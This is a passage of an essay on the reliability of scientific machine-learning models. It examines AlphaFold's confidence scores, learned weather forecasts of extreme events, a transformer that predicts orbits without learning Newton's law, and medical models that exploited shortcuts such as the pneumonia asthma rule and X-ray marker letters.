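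pLDDT alone would not have been enough here. It depends only on distances between nearby residues, so every residue in the second domain can score 91 even if the whole domain is in the wrong place.

A low pLDDT score can indicate that part of a protein has no fixed shape. Many proteins contain such stretches, and low pLDDT identifies them with an AUC of 0.897. Other low scores reflect failed predictions. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues describe a protein whose compact domain AlphaFold predicted well but whose long extension, which touches other proteins, scored low and was mostly wrong.

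### Checking predictions against X-ray data

To solve a structure by crystallography, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein, compute a map of where its electrons are and build a model of the atoms to fit the map. Some scientists had suggested that AlphaFold might be right where it disagreed with a published model. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested this by comparing 102 predictions directly with maps. They had computed the maps using AlphaFold's predictions rather than the published models, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

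The published models fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56 for the predictions. Correcting the predictions for large-scale bending and misplaced domains raised their average only to 0.67.

Terwilliger and colleagues also measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its position in the published model. For comparison, they did the same for pairs of experimental structures of one protein in two different crystals:

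| | Median difference | More than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score ranks the residues well, but one in ten of those in the top band was more than 2 Å from its experimental position, which is enough to mislead someone fitting a drug into a pocket. Not all of this is error, since the crystal pairs show that proteins flex, but the rate for AlphaFold's highest-scoring residues is double the rate between crystal pairs. Some of the excess must also come from misplaced domains, which pLDDT isn't designed to detect.

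Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 7 percent had side chains that clearly contradicted the map. The rate was the same for the 733 residues that the original publications had singled out for discussion, so AlphaFold was no more reliable for the residues of most interest to biologists.

The same predictions were very useful as a starting point. X-ray measurements lack some of the information needed to compute a map, but crystallographers can fill the gap if they already have a good guess at the structure. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) reports that Terwilliger's group tried this on 215 structures that had needed a more laborious method, and that AlphaFold's predictions were good enough for 208.

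### Proteins with two shapes

Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, often when they bind to something. They make a good test because a model that had learned the energetics of folding should find both. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, ran several versions of AlphaFold on 92 such proteins, most of them probably in its training data in both shapes. After more than 280,000 predictions, they had found both shapes for 32. They then tried seven proteins whose second shape AlphaFold could not have seen, and it succeeded with one. (Another method based on AlphaFold has since found the missing shape of one of the other six.)

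Selecting predictions by confidence score made the results worse. With one technique for getting AlphaFold to predict alternative shapes, about 30 percent of all predictions matched neither known shape, compared with nearly 70 percent of the highest-ranked predictions. A biologist who kept only the highest-ranked predictions would have discarded many correct ones.

In the inactive form of the bacterial protein RfaH, the tail forms a bundle of helices. When researchers make the tail on its own, it folds into a flat sheet instead. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold the tail's sequence alone, without the alignment from which it normally infers contacts, and it predicted helices all 25 times. It had apparently memorised the tail's shape in the complete protein. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (2025) followed this up with a version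 of the network that had not been trained on most of the alternative shapes, and concluded that AlphaFold2 relies on its training set to predict some of them.

A related protein in the training data can mislead AlphaFold in the same way. The human protein BCCIP has two versions, α and β, whose sequences are 80 percent identical but whose folds are completely different. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) lists BCCIP among several proteins that AlphaFold gets wrong because their relatives fold differently. The example is not quite conclusive, because experimenters determined the α version's structure while it was bound to a partner, and it may fold differently alone. But Chakravarty and colleagues also gave AlphaFold the partner, and it still predicted the β fold for α.

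Proteins known to switch folds are rare, so these failures are weak evidence of AlphaFold's average accuracy. The 2026 review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* concludes that current models readily predict a protein's dominant shape but often have trouble predicting its alternative shapes.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind small molecules such as drugs. On a standard benchmark, it placed about 81 percent of molecules within 2 Å of their true position. DiffDock, the model that helped identify enterololin's target, placed 38 percent that accurately.

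Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, asked whether such accuracy reflects the forces between atoms. They started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues help to hold it in its pocket. They changed the 11 residues that touch it in three ways:

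- They replaced all of them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that grip the ATP.
- They replaced all of them with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

AlphaFold 3 and three similar models mostly kept placing ATP in or near the old pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping. CDK2 was in their training data and they might have memorised it, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, which was not in the data. Three of the four models still put the molecule in nearly the same place. Across 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept more than half of its originally correct placements after each kind of change, and its confidence scores did little to indicate when this had happened.

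Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory. The comparison comes from simulations based on the forces between atoms, which estimated how much of the time ATP would stay in the pocket of CDK2:

| Version of CDK2 | Time in the pocket |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% |
| Glycine | 42% |
| Phenylalanine | 0% |
| Dissimilar residues | 0% |

The glycine test is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP might well stay there some of the time. The models' errors in the other two tests are hard to justify. Masters and colleagues suggest that most of the models' input doesn't change, because they search for relatives of the altered protein and find the same ones as before.

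The models were somewhat sensitive to physics. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negative tail with positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 eventually moved the molecule partly out of the pocket. In the simulations, however, the molecule did not stay in the pocket at all, even with a single positive charge.

### Mutations that leave the prediction unchanged

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (June 2026) extended this approach to whole proteins in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*. They took 200 proteins released after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff and replaced 5 to 70 percent of their residues with badly unsuitable ones. AlphaFold 3 still predicted the original fold for the average single-chain protein with 40 percent of residues changed. Its average confidence score with 20 percent changed was 0.62, above the usual threshold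 of 0.6 for a confident prediction. Again, nobody made the mutant proteins. A few may keep their shape, but it is very unlikely that most do.

They also report that AlphaFold 3 gives higher confidence scores when its training data contain a similar structure, with a correlation of 0.39, and take this as a sign that the score partly measures familiarity. It probably does, but the correlation alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the score. If AlphaFold is more accurate on familiar shapes, a good confidence score should be higher for them. The mutants are better evidence of a problem, because their scores stayed high after the reason for confidence was gone.

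AlphaFold normally produces five candidate structures and ranks them by confidence. The candidates are usually so alike that ranking the wrong one first makes little difference. In the same study, AlphaFold 3 ranked the most accurate candidate first only about a quarter of the time, hardly better than the one in five expected from guessing. The average loss from the wrong choice was about 0.01 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and the largest was 0.17.

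### What a calibrated score can replace

AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, is well calibrated on average for the kinds of protein whose structures experimenters solve and publish, which are mostly natural and stable. Proteins that switch between folds and heavily mutated proteins are unlike most of these, which makes both the predicted structure and the score less reliable. Unlike a proof kernel, which shares nothing with the AI system whose work it checks, the score comes from the same network as the structure and was learned from the same archive, so whatever causes an error in the structure may also cause one in the score.

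For ordinary natural proteins, the scores can replace a good deal of laboratory work. A biologist who wants to know roughly what a domain looks like, or where to cut a protein so that it will crystallise, can often rely on a high pLDDT and a low PAE. Even drug discovery may not need a perfect structure. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) cites earlier studies in which researchers searching for new binding molecules found similar numbers, of similar quality, whether they used AlphaFold 2 models or experimental structures. They still had to test the molecules, so a wrong structure would have wasted their time but not led them to a false conclusion.

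The scores are much less useful when a conclusion depends on the positions of a few atoms. Suppose ten residues line a pocket, all with a pLDDT above 90. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of being more than 2 Å off, the chance that all ten were within 2 Å would be only 35 percent. Errors tend to cluster, so the real chance is probably higher, but the ten scores aren't enough to calculate it. The prediction also leaves out whatever the pocket normally contains, unless the user includes it in the input to a model such as AlphaFold 3. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend checking details like these by experiment.

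Users can also check a prediction in ways that don't depend on its confidence scores. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops sharply when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 related sequences, which a user can count. Masters and colleagues recommend looking for overlapping atoms and running physical simulations. Feldman and colleagues suggest comparing the prediction with one from ESMFold, a less accurate model that works without an alignment and responds more to mutations. Agreement between the two would be only modest evidence that the structure is right, since ESMFold also learned from known structures.

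AlphaFold's confidence scores are least helpful for finding out what a mutation does. If AlphaFold predicts the normal structure for a mutated sequence with high confidence, the mutation may be harmless, or it may have had little effect on the network's calculation. A theory of folding would let a biologist tell which, by calculating whether the mutant protein is still stable. Without one, somebody has to make the protein and measure it.

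## Weather forecasts and planetary orbits predicted without physical laws

Researchers can check a weather forecast within days and without setting up an experiment, so forecasting is a good test of how far a track record can replace understanding. Neural networks trained on past weather now compete with models that solve the equations of the atmosphere, though researchers disagree about how well they handle weather more extreme than any in their training data. Planetary orbits are a simpler case. Physicists know the law that governs them, so researchers can check whether a network that predicts orbits has learned that law.

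### Two ways to make a forecast

A physical forecast starts from an estimate of the present wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in millions of boxes covering the globe. A computer applies the laws of motion and heat, including a form of the Navier–Stokes equations, to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. Many clouds and gusts are smaller than a box, so meteorologists represent them with approximate formulas tuned to past observations, which means that even a physical model is partly based on past weather.

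A learned model typically uses a network, rather than physical equations, to calculate the state of the whole atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. A ten-day forecast takes 40 such steps, each starting from the previous result. Most of these networks learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the weather in recent decades that uses a physical model to fill the gaps between observations. Trained networks run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physical models, according to *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They still depend on physics indirectly, through ERA5 and usually through a starting state that a physical model helped to estimate.

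The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) added a learned model called AIFS to its regular forecasts in February 2025, alongside its physical model, and began issuing ensemble forecasts from a learned model that July. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, often about 50, that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in random choices made during the calculation. If 10 of 50 forecasts show a storm, the forecast chance of a storm is 20 percent.

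ECMWF compares forecasts from both models with its later estimate of what the weather actually was, and with readings from weather stations and balloons. One of its main scores is the anomaly correlation:

ACC = Σ(f − c)(a − c) / √( Σ(f − c)² · Σ(a − c)² )

Here f is the forecast, a is the later estimate and c is the normal value for that place and date. Subtracting c prevents a model from raising its score just by predicting that July will be warm. ECMWF tracks how many days ahead it can forecast before this correlation drops below 80 percent.

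### Computational reliabilism

Some philosophers think a good enough record justifies belief by itself. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended "computational reliabilism", the view that people may believe the output of an opaque computation if the computation is reliable. They built on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it, as when people trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Formanek listed four sources of evidence for reliability: tests of the program and its results, agreement among different models, a history of success and failure, and expert judgement. People can collect all four without following the computation. Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the view to AI. Their definition, which Doboszewski and Elder quote, requires trustworthy results "most of the time".

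Weather forecasting suits this view very well. A forecast concerns weather that hasn't happened yet, so the answer can't have leaked into the training data, as Shah suspected had happened with the aftershock network. The answer comes from thermometers, which don't depend on the network. Two forecasts a day for a year, checked on a grid of 244,450 patches of land, also give about 179 million temperature comparisons at a single lead time (the time between making a forecast and the moment it describes). Neighbouring patches have similar weather, so there are far fewer independent tests, but still many more than AlphaFold's developers had at CASP14.

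A process can be reliable for one class of cases and unreliable for another, and average scores barely reflect errors in rare cases. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counted 162,751 heat records in 2020, or about one in 1,100 comparisons. A record was a temperature higher than any in the same place and month from 1979 to 2017. Suppose a model's typical error were 2°C on ordinary days and 4°C on records. Its overall root-mean-square error would be about 2.003°C, too close to 2°C for anyone looking only at the average to notice the problem.

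### A network that had never met a strong cyclone

Sun and colleagues deliberately created such a blind spot by removing the strongest tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, one of the early learned weather models. They chose which storms to remove by central pressure, measured in hectopascals (hPa), because lower pressure means a stronger storm. They trained five copies of the network on each of five data sets and tested all 25 on Category 5 storms, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

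| Removed from the 1979–2015 training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| All tropical samples below 988 hPa, roughly Categories 3 to 5 | Far too weak |
| The same, but only in the Western Pacific | Much better in that ocean, though usually short of the full network |
| The same, but only in the North Atlantic | Much better in that ocean, though short of the full network |

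For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on strong cyclones showed the storm's pressure falling below 970 hPa, the threshold for a Category 5 storm in these data. Every forecast from networks trained without such cyclones showed Lee weakening at first, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa. These networks also predicted weakening when Sun and colleagues started them from storms already stronger than any in their training data.

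The random removal shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause the fault. The networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, on weaker storms and on the paths of strong storms, so nobody could have detected the fault from their everyday scores before a very strong storm arrived. This is the kind of evidence needed to support Zittrain's worry about undetected error, although the researchers created the gap in the training data themselves.

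The results for single oceans are more encouraging, because a network could apply what it learned about strong tropical cyclones in one ocean to those in another. It couldn't apply what it learned from the deep low-pressure systems of the middle latitudes to tropical cyclones, although those systems remained in all the training sets. Mid-latitude systems get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour.

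Even the networks with all the data broke a basic rule of cyclone physics. Above the lowest layer of air, the pull towards a cyclone's centre should approximately balance the forces from the rotation of the wind and the Earth:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Z is the height at which the air reaches a given pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, g is gravity and f depends on latitude. The forecasts violated this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. So a network can forecast a strong cyclone fairly well without reproducing the physics that holds it together.

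### Unprecedented rain in Dubai

Learned models have also forecast some unprecedented weather correctly. In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. Average rainfall over the surrounding area peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, while the highest such figure in the models' training data was 33. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that AIFS and Google DeepMind's GraphCast both predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. ECMWF's physical model also forecast the storm well.

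The researchers argue that the networks had learned from similar storms elsewhere, some of them wetter, and call this "translocation". To test this, they trained GraphCast further on altered data in which no similar storm outside Dubai produced more than 30 millimetres of rain. Its forecast for Dubai then fell to just over 30 millimetres, though it still got the winds and pressure right.

This supports their explanation but doesn't quite rule out extrapolation from weaker storms. Capping the rain gave GraphCast many false examples in which powerful storms produced only 30 millimetres, and a network able to extrapolate might have learned that limit too. Removing storms, as in the cyclone experiment, is a cleaner test because it adds no false examples. Other evidence counts against extrapolation. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 millimetres for five storms that dropped about 90 or more, even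 though its training data included a similar storm with 126. Some of this shortfall arises because such networks tend to blur small features, largely regardless of how rare an event is.

### Who forecasts records better?

Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. The learned models mostly beat HRES in overall accuracy, but HRES forecast record heat, cold and wind better at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far a record exceeded the old one, as if there were a soft cap on their forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

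Two preprints from October 2026 dispute this conclusion. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) point out that GraphCast and similar models give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, and the record is 41°C. A forecast of 40°C has an expected squared error of 4, while a forecast of either 38°C or 42°C has an expected squared error of 8. A network trained this way will therefore predict 40°C, which is below the record, even if its training data contained many days at 42°C. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 42°C.

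This explains why the learned models underestimate records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES was more accurate on them. In the example, the forecast of 40°C is always 2°C too low when a record is broken. A single simulation would be exactly right half the time and 4°C too low the other half, which gives a larger root-mean-square error. Wessel and colleagues also report that HRES's forecast was above the average of ECMWF's physical ensemble on more than 80 percent of records, whereas a simulation picked at random should be above it about half the time. HRES must have had some other advantage, perhaps its finer grid or a tendency to forecast temperatures that are too high.

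Comparing ensembles avoids the problem because each one gives a probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. In the example, a forecast of a 50 percent chance of a record scores 0.25 either way. A forecast that rules a record out scores 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. The score covers every day, so a model can't do well by predicting records constantly.

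Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on land temperatures in 2022. They included a version of the physical ensemble with a standard statistical correction, because weather services usually correct its output before issuing a forecast.

| Ensemble | Reduction in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast |
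|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The learned ensembles gave much more trustworthy probabilities. Correcting the physical ensemble made it miss far fewer records, but it then predicted too many. Even after the correction, both learned ensembles had better Brier scores.

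Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, made the test harder by counting as records only values that exceeded everything from 1979 to 2021. This matters because the archived WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 come from a version trained on data through 2021, so some of the records in the other preprint may not have been new to it. They also raised the threshold above the old record in steps, scaled to how much the yearly extremes normally vary. Four learned ensembles beat the physical one for heat and cold at almost every threshold and lead time. Their advantage grew with the threshold for heat but shrank for wind.

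The choice of reference data can also change which model ranks first. When Van Velthoven and colleagues went back to single forecasts for 2020, some rankings reversed depending on whether they treated ERA5 or ECMWF's own starting estimates as the truth. Zhang and colleagues had tried a common reference for some of their models and still found HRES ahead. The two preprints also differ about the physical ensemble. One finds that it predicts too few heat records, while the other finds that it predicts too many extreme ones. These findings could both be right, because the preprints use different references and look at different parts of the tail.

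These results are more consistent with the cyclone experiment than they first appear. A record temperature in one place may be ordinary elsewhere, so a network could predict it correctly by applying what it learned from other places. Predicting an event stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data is a much harder test, and there are few such events to test on.

Learned ensembles still forecast some features of real cyclones poorly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the design behind WeatherNext 2, located storms better than the physical ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 cyclones in 2025, but usually made their peak winds too weak. Adding cyclone measurements to the training data may help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which also learned from a database of these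 measurements. Its developers report that it forecasts intensity better than a specialised physical model, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it. Learned models can also do worse on unusual paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon paths better than physical models overall, but did worse on the few that turned suddenly.

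### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In weather it is hard to say what a network should have learned, since even the physical models contain approximations. Planetary motion has a short answer. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also governs falling objects and tides:

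F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the positions.

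To find out what it had learned, they used an "inductive bias probe". A network's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way and not another. Imagine a counter on a row of squares, and a network that sees only lists of moves. "Right, stay" and "stay, right" lead to the same square. If the network has learned that there is a row of squares, then anything it is taught about the first list should carry over to the second. For orbits, the probe works like this:

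1. Choose the facts that determine what happens next according to Newton. These are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, together called the state.
2. Invent a small new task, in which the right answer is some simple function of the state.
3. Train a copy of the network a little further on a few examples of this task, and record its answers for other orbits.
4. Repeat this for 100 invented tasks, starting from the original network each time.
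5. For each pair of orbits, measure how closely the answers for one match the answers for the other across all the tasks.
6. Do the same with a simple model that receives the state directly, and compare the two sets of results.

If the network relied on the Newtonian state, it would treat two orbits alike whenever their states were similar. Instead, it often gave different answers for orbits in similar states, and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

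The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and used symbolic regression to look for a law in its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The software combines variables and constants with operations such as multiplication and sine, keeps the formulas that fit well without being too long, then varies them and tries again. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave the state to a model directly, the same search found Newton's law every time.

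Symbolic regression always returns a formula, so the strange formulas mainly show that the network's answers followed no stable law. They shouldn't be read as theories encoded in the network. The comparison with the simple model is also somewhat unfair. The force on a light planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its orbit hardly depends on that mass. The network was given only positions, so it could barely have inferred the mass, while the simple model was given it. Even so, a network that had learned how gravity works could have got the dependence on distance right, and three of the five formulas don't include distance.

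### Assumptions that lead to Newton's law

Pablo Lemos and colleagues had already recovered Newton's law from a network in 2023. They trained it on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and large moons, then applied symbolic regression to the part that calculated forces. In simplified form, the network had to calculate the acceleration of each body i as

aᵢ = (1/mᵢ) · Σ f(i, j)

where f is the force on it from each other body j. The training set the masses and the function f, but people had supplied the rest. They built in Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass, and his third, that two bodies pull on each other equally and in opposite directions. They also required the law to be the same everywhere and in every direction. After that, the network only had to find out how the force depends on mass and distance. This is a real discovery from data, but Lemos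 and colleagues had already given it the idea of a force.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026), a reply to Vafa, relies on weaker assumptions. It traces part of the failure to how the first network received its data. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. After training, its internal map of positions was still poor, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate a force that depends on distance.

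Liu and colleagues made three changes. They used ordinary numbers for the coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The third change was to limit how much of the past the network could see. Newton's law gives the next position from the last two, if the time step Δ is short:

x(t + Δ) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δ) − Δ² · GM · x(t) / |x(t)|³

M is the Sun's mass and x is the planet's position relative to the Sun. A network given a long stretch of orbit can fit an ellipse to it and continue the curve, but a network given only the last few positions has to compute the acceleration. Liu and colleagues report that networks given long stretches ended up with Kepler's ellipses, while those given only a few positions developed representations of Newton's forces.

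Liu and colleagues fixed the failure that Vafa and colleagues found, so it is not a limit on transformers in general. But their fix relied partly on already knowing that gravity depends only on the present state, and they tested it on ideal orbits around a single sun. Someone studying an unknown process wouldn't know whether to hide the past from the network, because some processes depend on their history. Good predictions wouldn't settle the question, since Kepler's ellipses predict these orbits as well as Newton's forces do.

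### What a track record licenses

A good record justifies relying on a model for the kind of question it has answered many times under similar conditions. Learned weather models have such a record for everyday forecasts. There is also a strong case for relying on learned ensembles to forecast local heat records, although the best evidence comes from one year. Users of these models should ask for separate scores for the events they care about. For the rarest events, even a perfect score proves little. The six years that Sun and colleagues tested included only 20 Category 5 cyclones, and a model that fails on one such storm in seven would still have nearly a 5 percent chance of getting all 20 right.

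Forecasters have reason to expect physical equations to hold in unprecedented weather, because the equations aren't limited to past conditions. They can't get that reason from a model's past record. But forecasts based on the equations can still be wrong, and the physical ensemble missed about four in ten heat records in 2022. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physical and AI models side by side. If the two disagree about a coming storm, forecasters know before it arrives that a forecast may be wrong. Agreement is less reassuring, because both models usually start from the same estimate of the present weather and can share its errors.

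A record of accurate predictions also doesn't extend to new questions about the same thing. The orbit network could predict where a planet would be next week, but not how hard the Sun was pulling on it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives an older example. In the mid-nineteenth century, William Farr found that cholera deaths in London were higher in low-lying districts, and blamed the bad air that he thought collected there. The pattern was real, but it arose because those districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. A network trained on his records could have predicted which neighbourhoods would suffer most in the next outbreak, but it would have given nobody a reason to change the water supply.

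## Medical models that were accurate for the wrong reasons

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The researchers wanted to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and also safer for people who don't need a hospital. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs like the one-neuron aftershock formula. The researchers still decided not to try the networks on patients, because of a problem they had noticed in a different model.

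That model was a list of if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but anyone could read it. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that when the researchers asked them about the rule, they thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule described the records correctly, but a hospital that followed it would send some of its most vulnerable patients home.

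### How a dangerous model passes its test

An invented example shows why a held-out test can't detect this problem. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients:

| Group | Patients | Care they received | Died | Would have died at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, no asthma | 4,000 | Ordinary ward | 2% | 2% |
| 65 or over, no asthma | 5,000 | Ordinary ward | 16% | 20% |
| Asthma | 1,000 | Intensive care | 5% | 25% |

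A model learns the death rates in the fourth column, and the hospital plans to send home anyone with a predicted risk below 6 percent. In held-out records from the same hospital, the model has an AUC of 0.71, and 5 percent of asthma patients die, as predicted. When the hospital starts using the model, it sends the next 1,000 asthma patients home, and 250 of them die instead of the predicted 50.

For this decision, the hospital needs a model that ranks patients by the last column. But such a model would have an AUC of only 0.64 on the held-out records, because it would give the highest scores to asthma patients, few of whom died. Anyone who chose between the two models by test score would therefore pick the dangerous one.

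The records show who dies under the care that doctors already give, but the hospital needs to know who would die without it. The hospital itself causes the distribution shift when it changes that care. Testing the model at another hospital would not help if doctors there also sent asthma patients to intensive care. A randomised trial could show who would die without that care, but Caruana and colleagues point out that withholding care to collect better data is usually unethical.

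### Reading the model and repairing it

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule because the simpler model had, though nobody found the rule inside a network. They knew how to fix that fault, for instance by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they gave up on the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received extra care, a network could have learned that pregnancy is protective. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma, because the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

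Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to 14,199 of the old records with a more flexible kind of readable model:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant and each x is a fact about the patient, such as age or blood pressure. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one fact raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. Doctors can see every curve on a graph and every pair on a coloured map. The model had an AUC of 0.857 on held-out patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a much less readable method that combines hundreds of decision trees. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model lost little or no accuracy.

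The asthma curve again showed a lower risk, and the researchers could delete or redraw it. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to protect patients, perhaps because these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate graph had a gap because the records gave a rate of 0 for 91 percent of patients, apparently including everyone whose rate was normal.

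But a readable model shows only the pattern, and doctors had to explain it. They questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, and they might easily accept a false pattern that seemed plausible. Removing the asthma curve might not fully fix the model, because it could still pick up some of the same misleading signal from wheezing, another of the 46 inputs. If doctors redraw the curve instead, they have to decide how dangerous untreated asthma is with little evidence from the records.

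### Letters in the corner of an X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers announced neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. To find out what such networks had learned, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained their own in the same way for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 images of COVID-19 came from journal articles and websites, while the 112,120 images without it came from a single US hospital. Shortcuts were very easy to learn because any visible difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly in the training data.

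The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection, even though their positive and negative examples all came from one region. The researchers ruled out some less worrying explanations by showing that the problem persisted with simpler networks and when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

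To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributes to the network's output. The maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the image edges and the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

The researchers then confirmed this by swapping the letters between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, no more than about four had as large an effect. This experiment is better evidence than the maps, and it required only the ability to alter an image and run the network again.

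Testing at a new hospital revealed the problem, but might not have revealed all of it. Networks could predict a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back, about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If either was correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a network could use it and still pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

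*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later looked for differences in sharpness and contrast in four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. It found them in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three curated by medical professionals. One of those three, BIMCV, is from the same Spanish project as the positive images that DeGrave and his colleagues had combined with negative images from elsewhere. So careful curation seems to help, but a clean collection can become misleading when someone combines it with another.

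### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical record software to hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores every patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, which is simple enough for a person to follow, but it was proprietary, so commercial secrecy rather than technical opacity kept outsiders from freely inspecting it.

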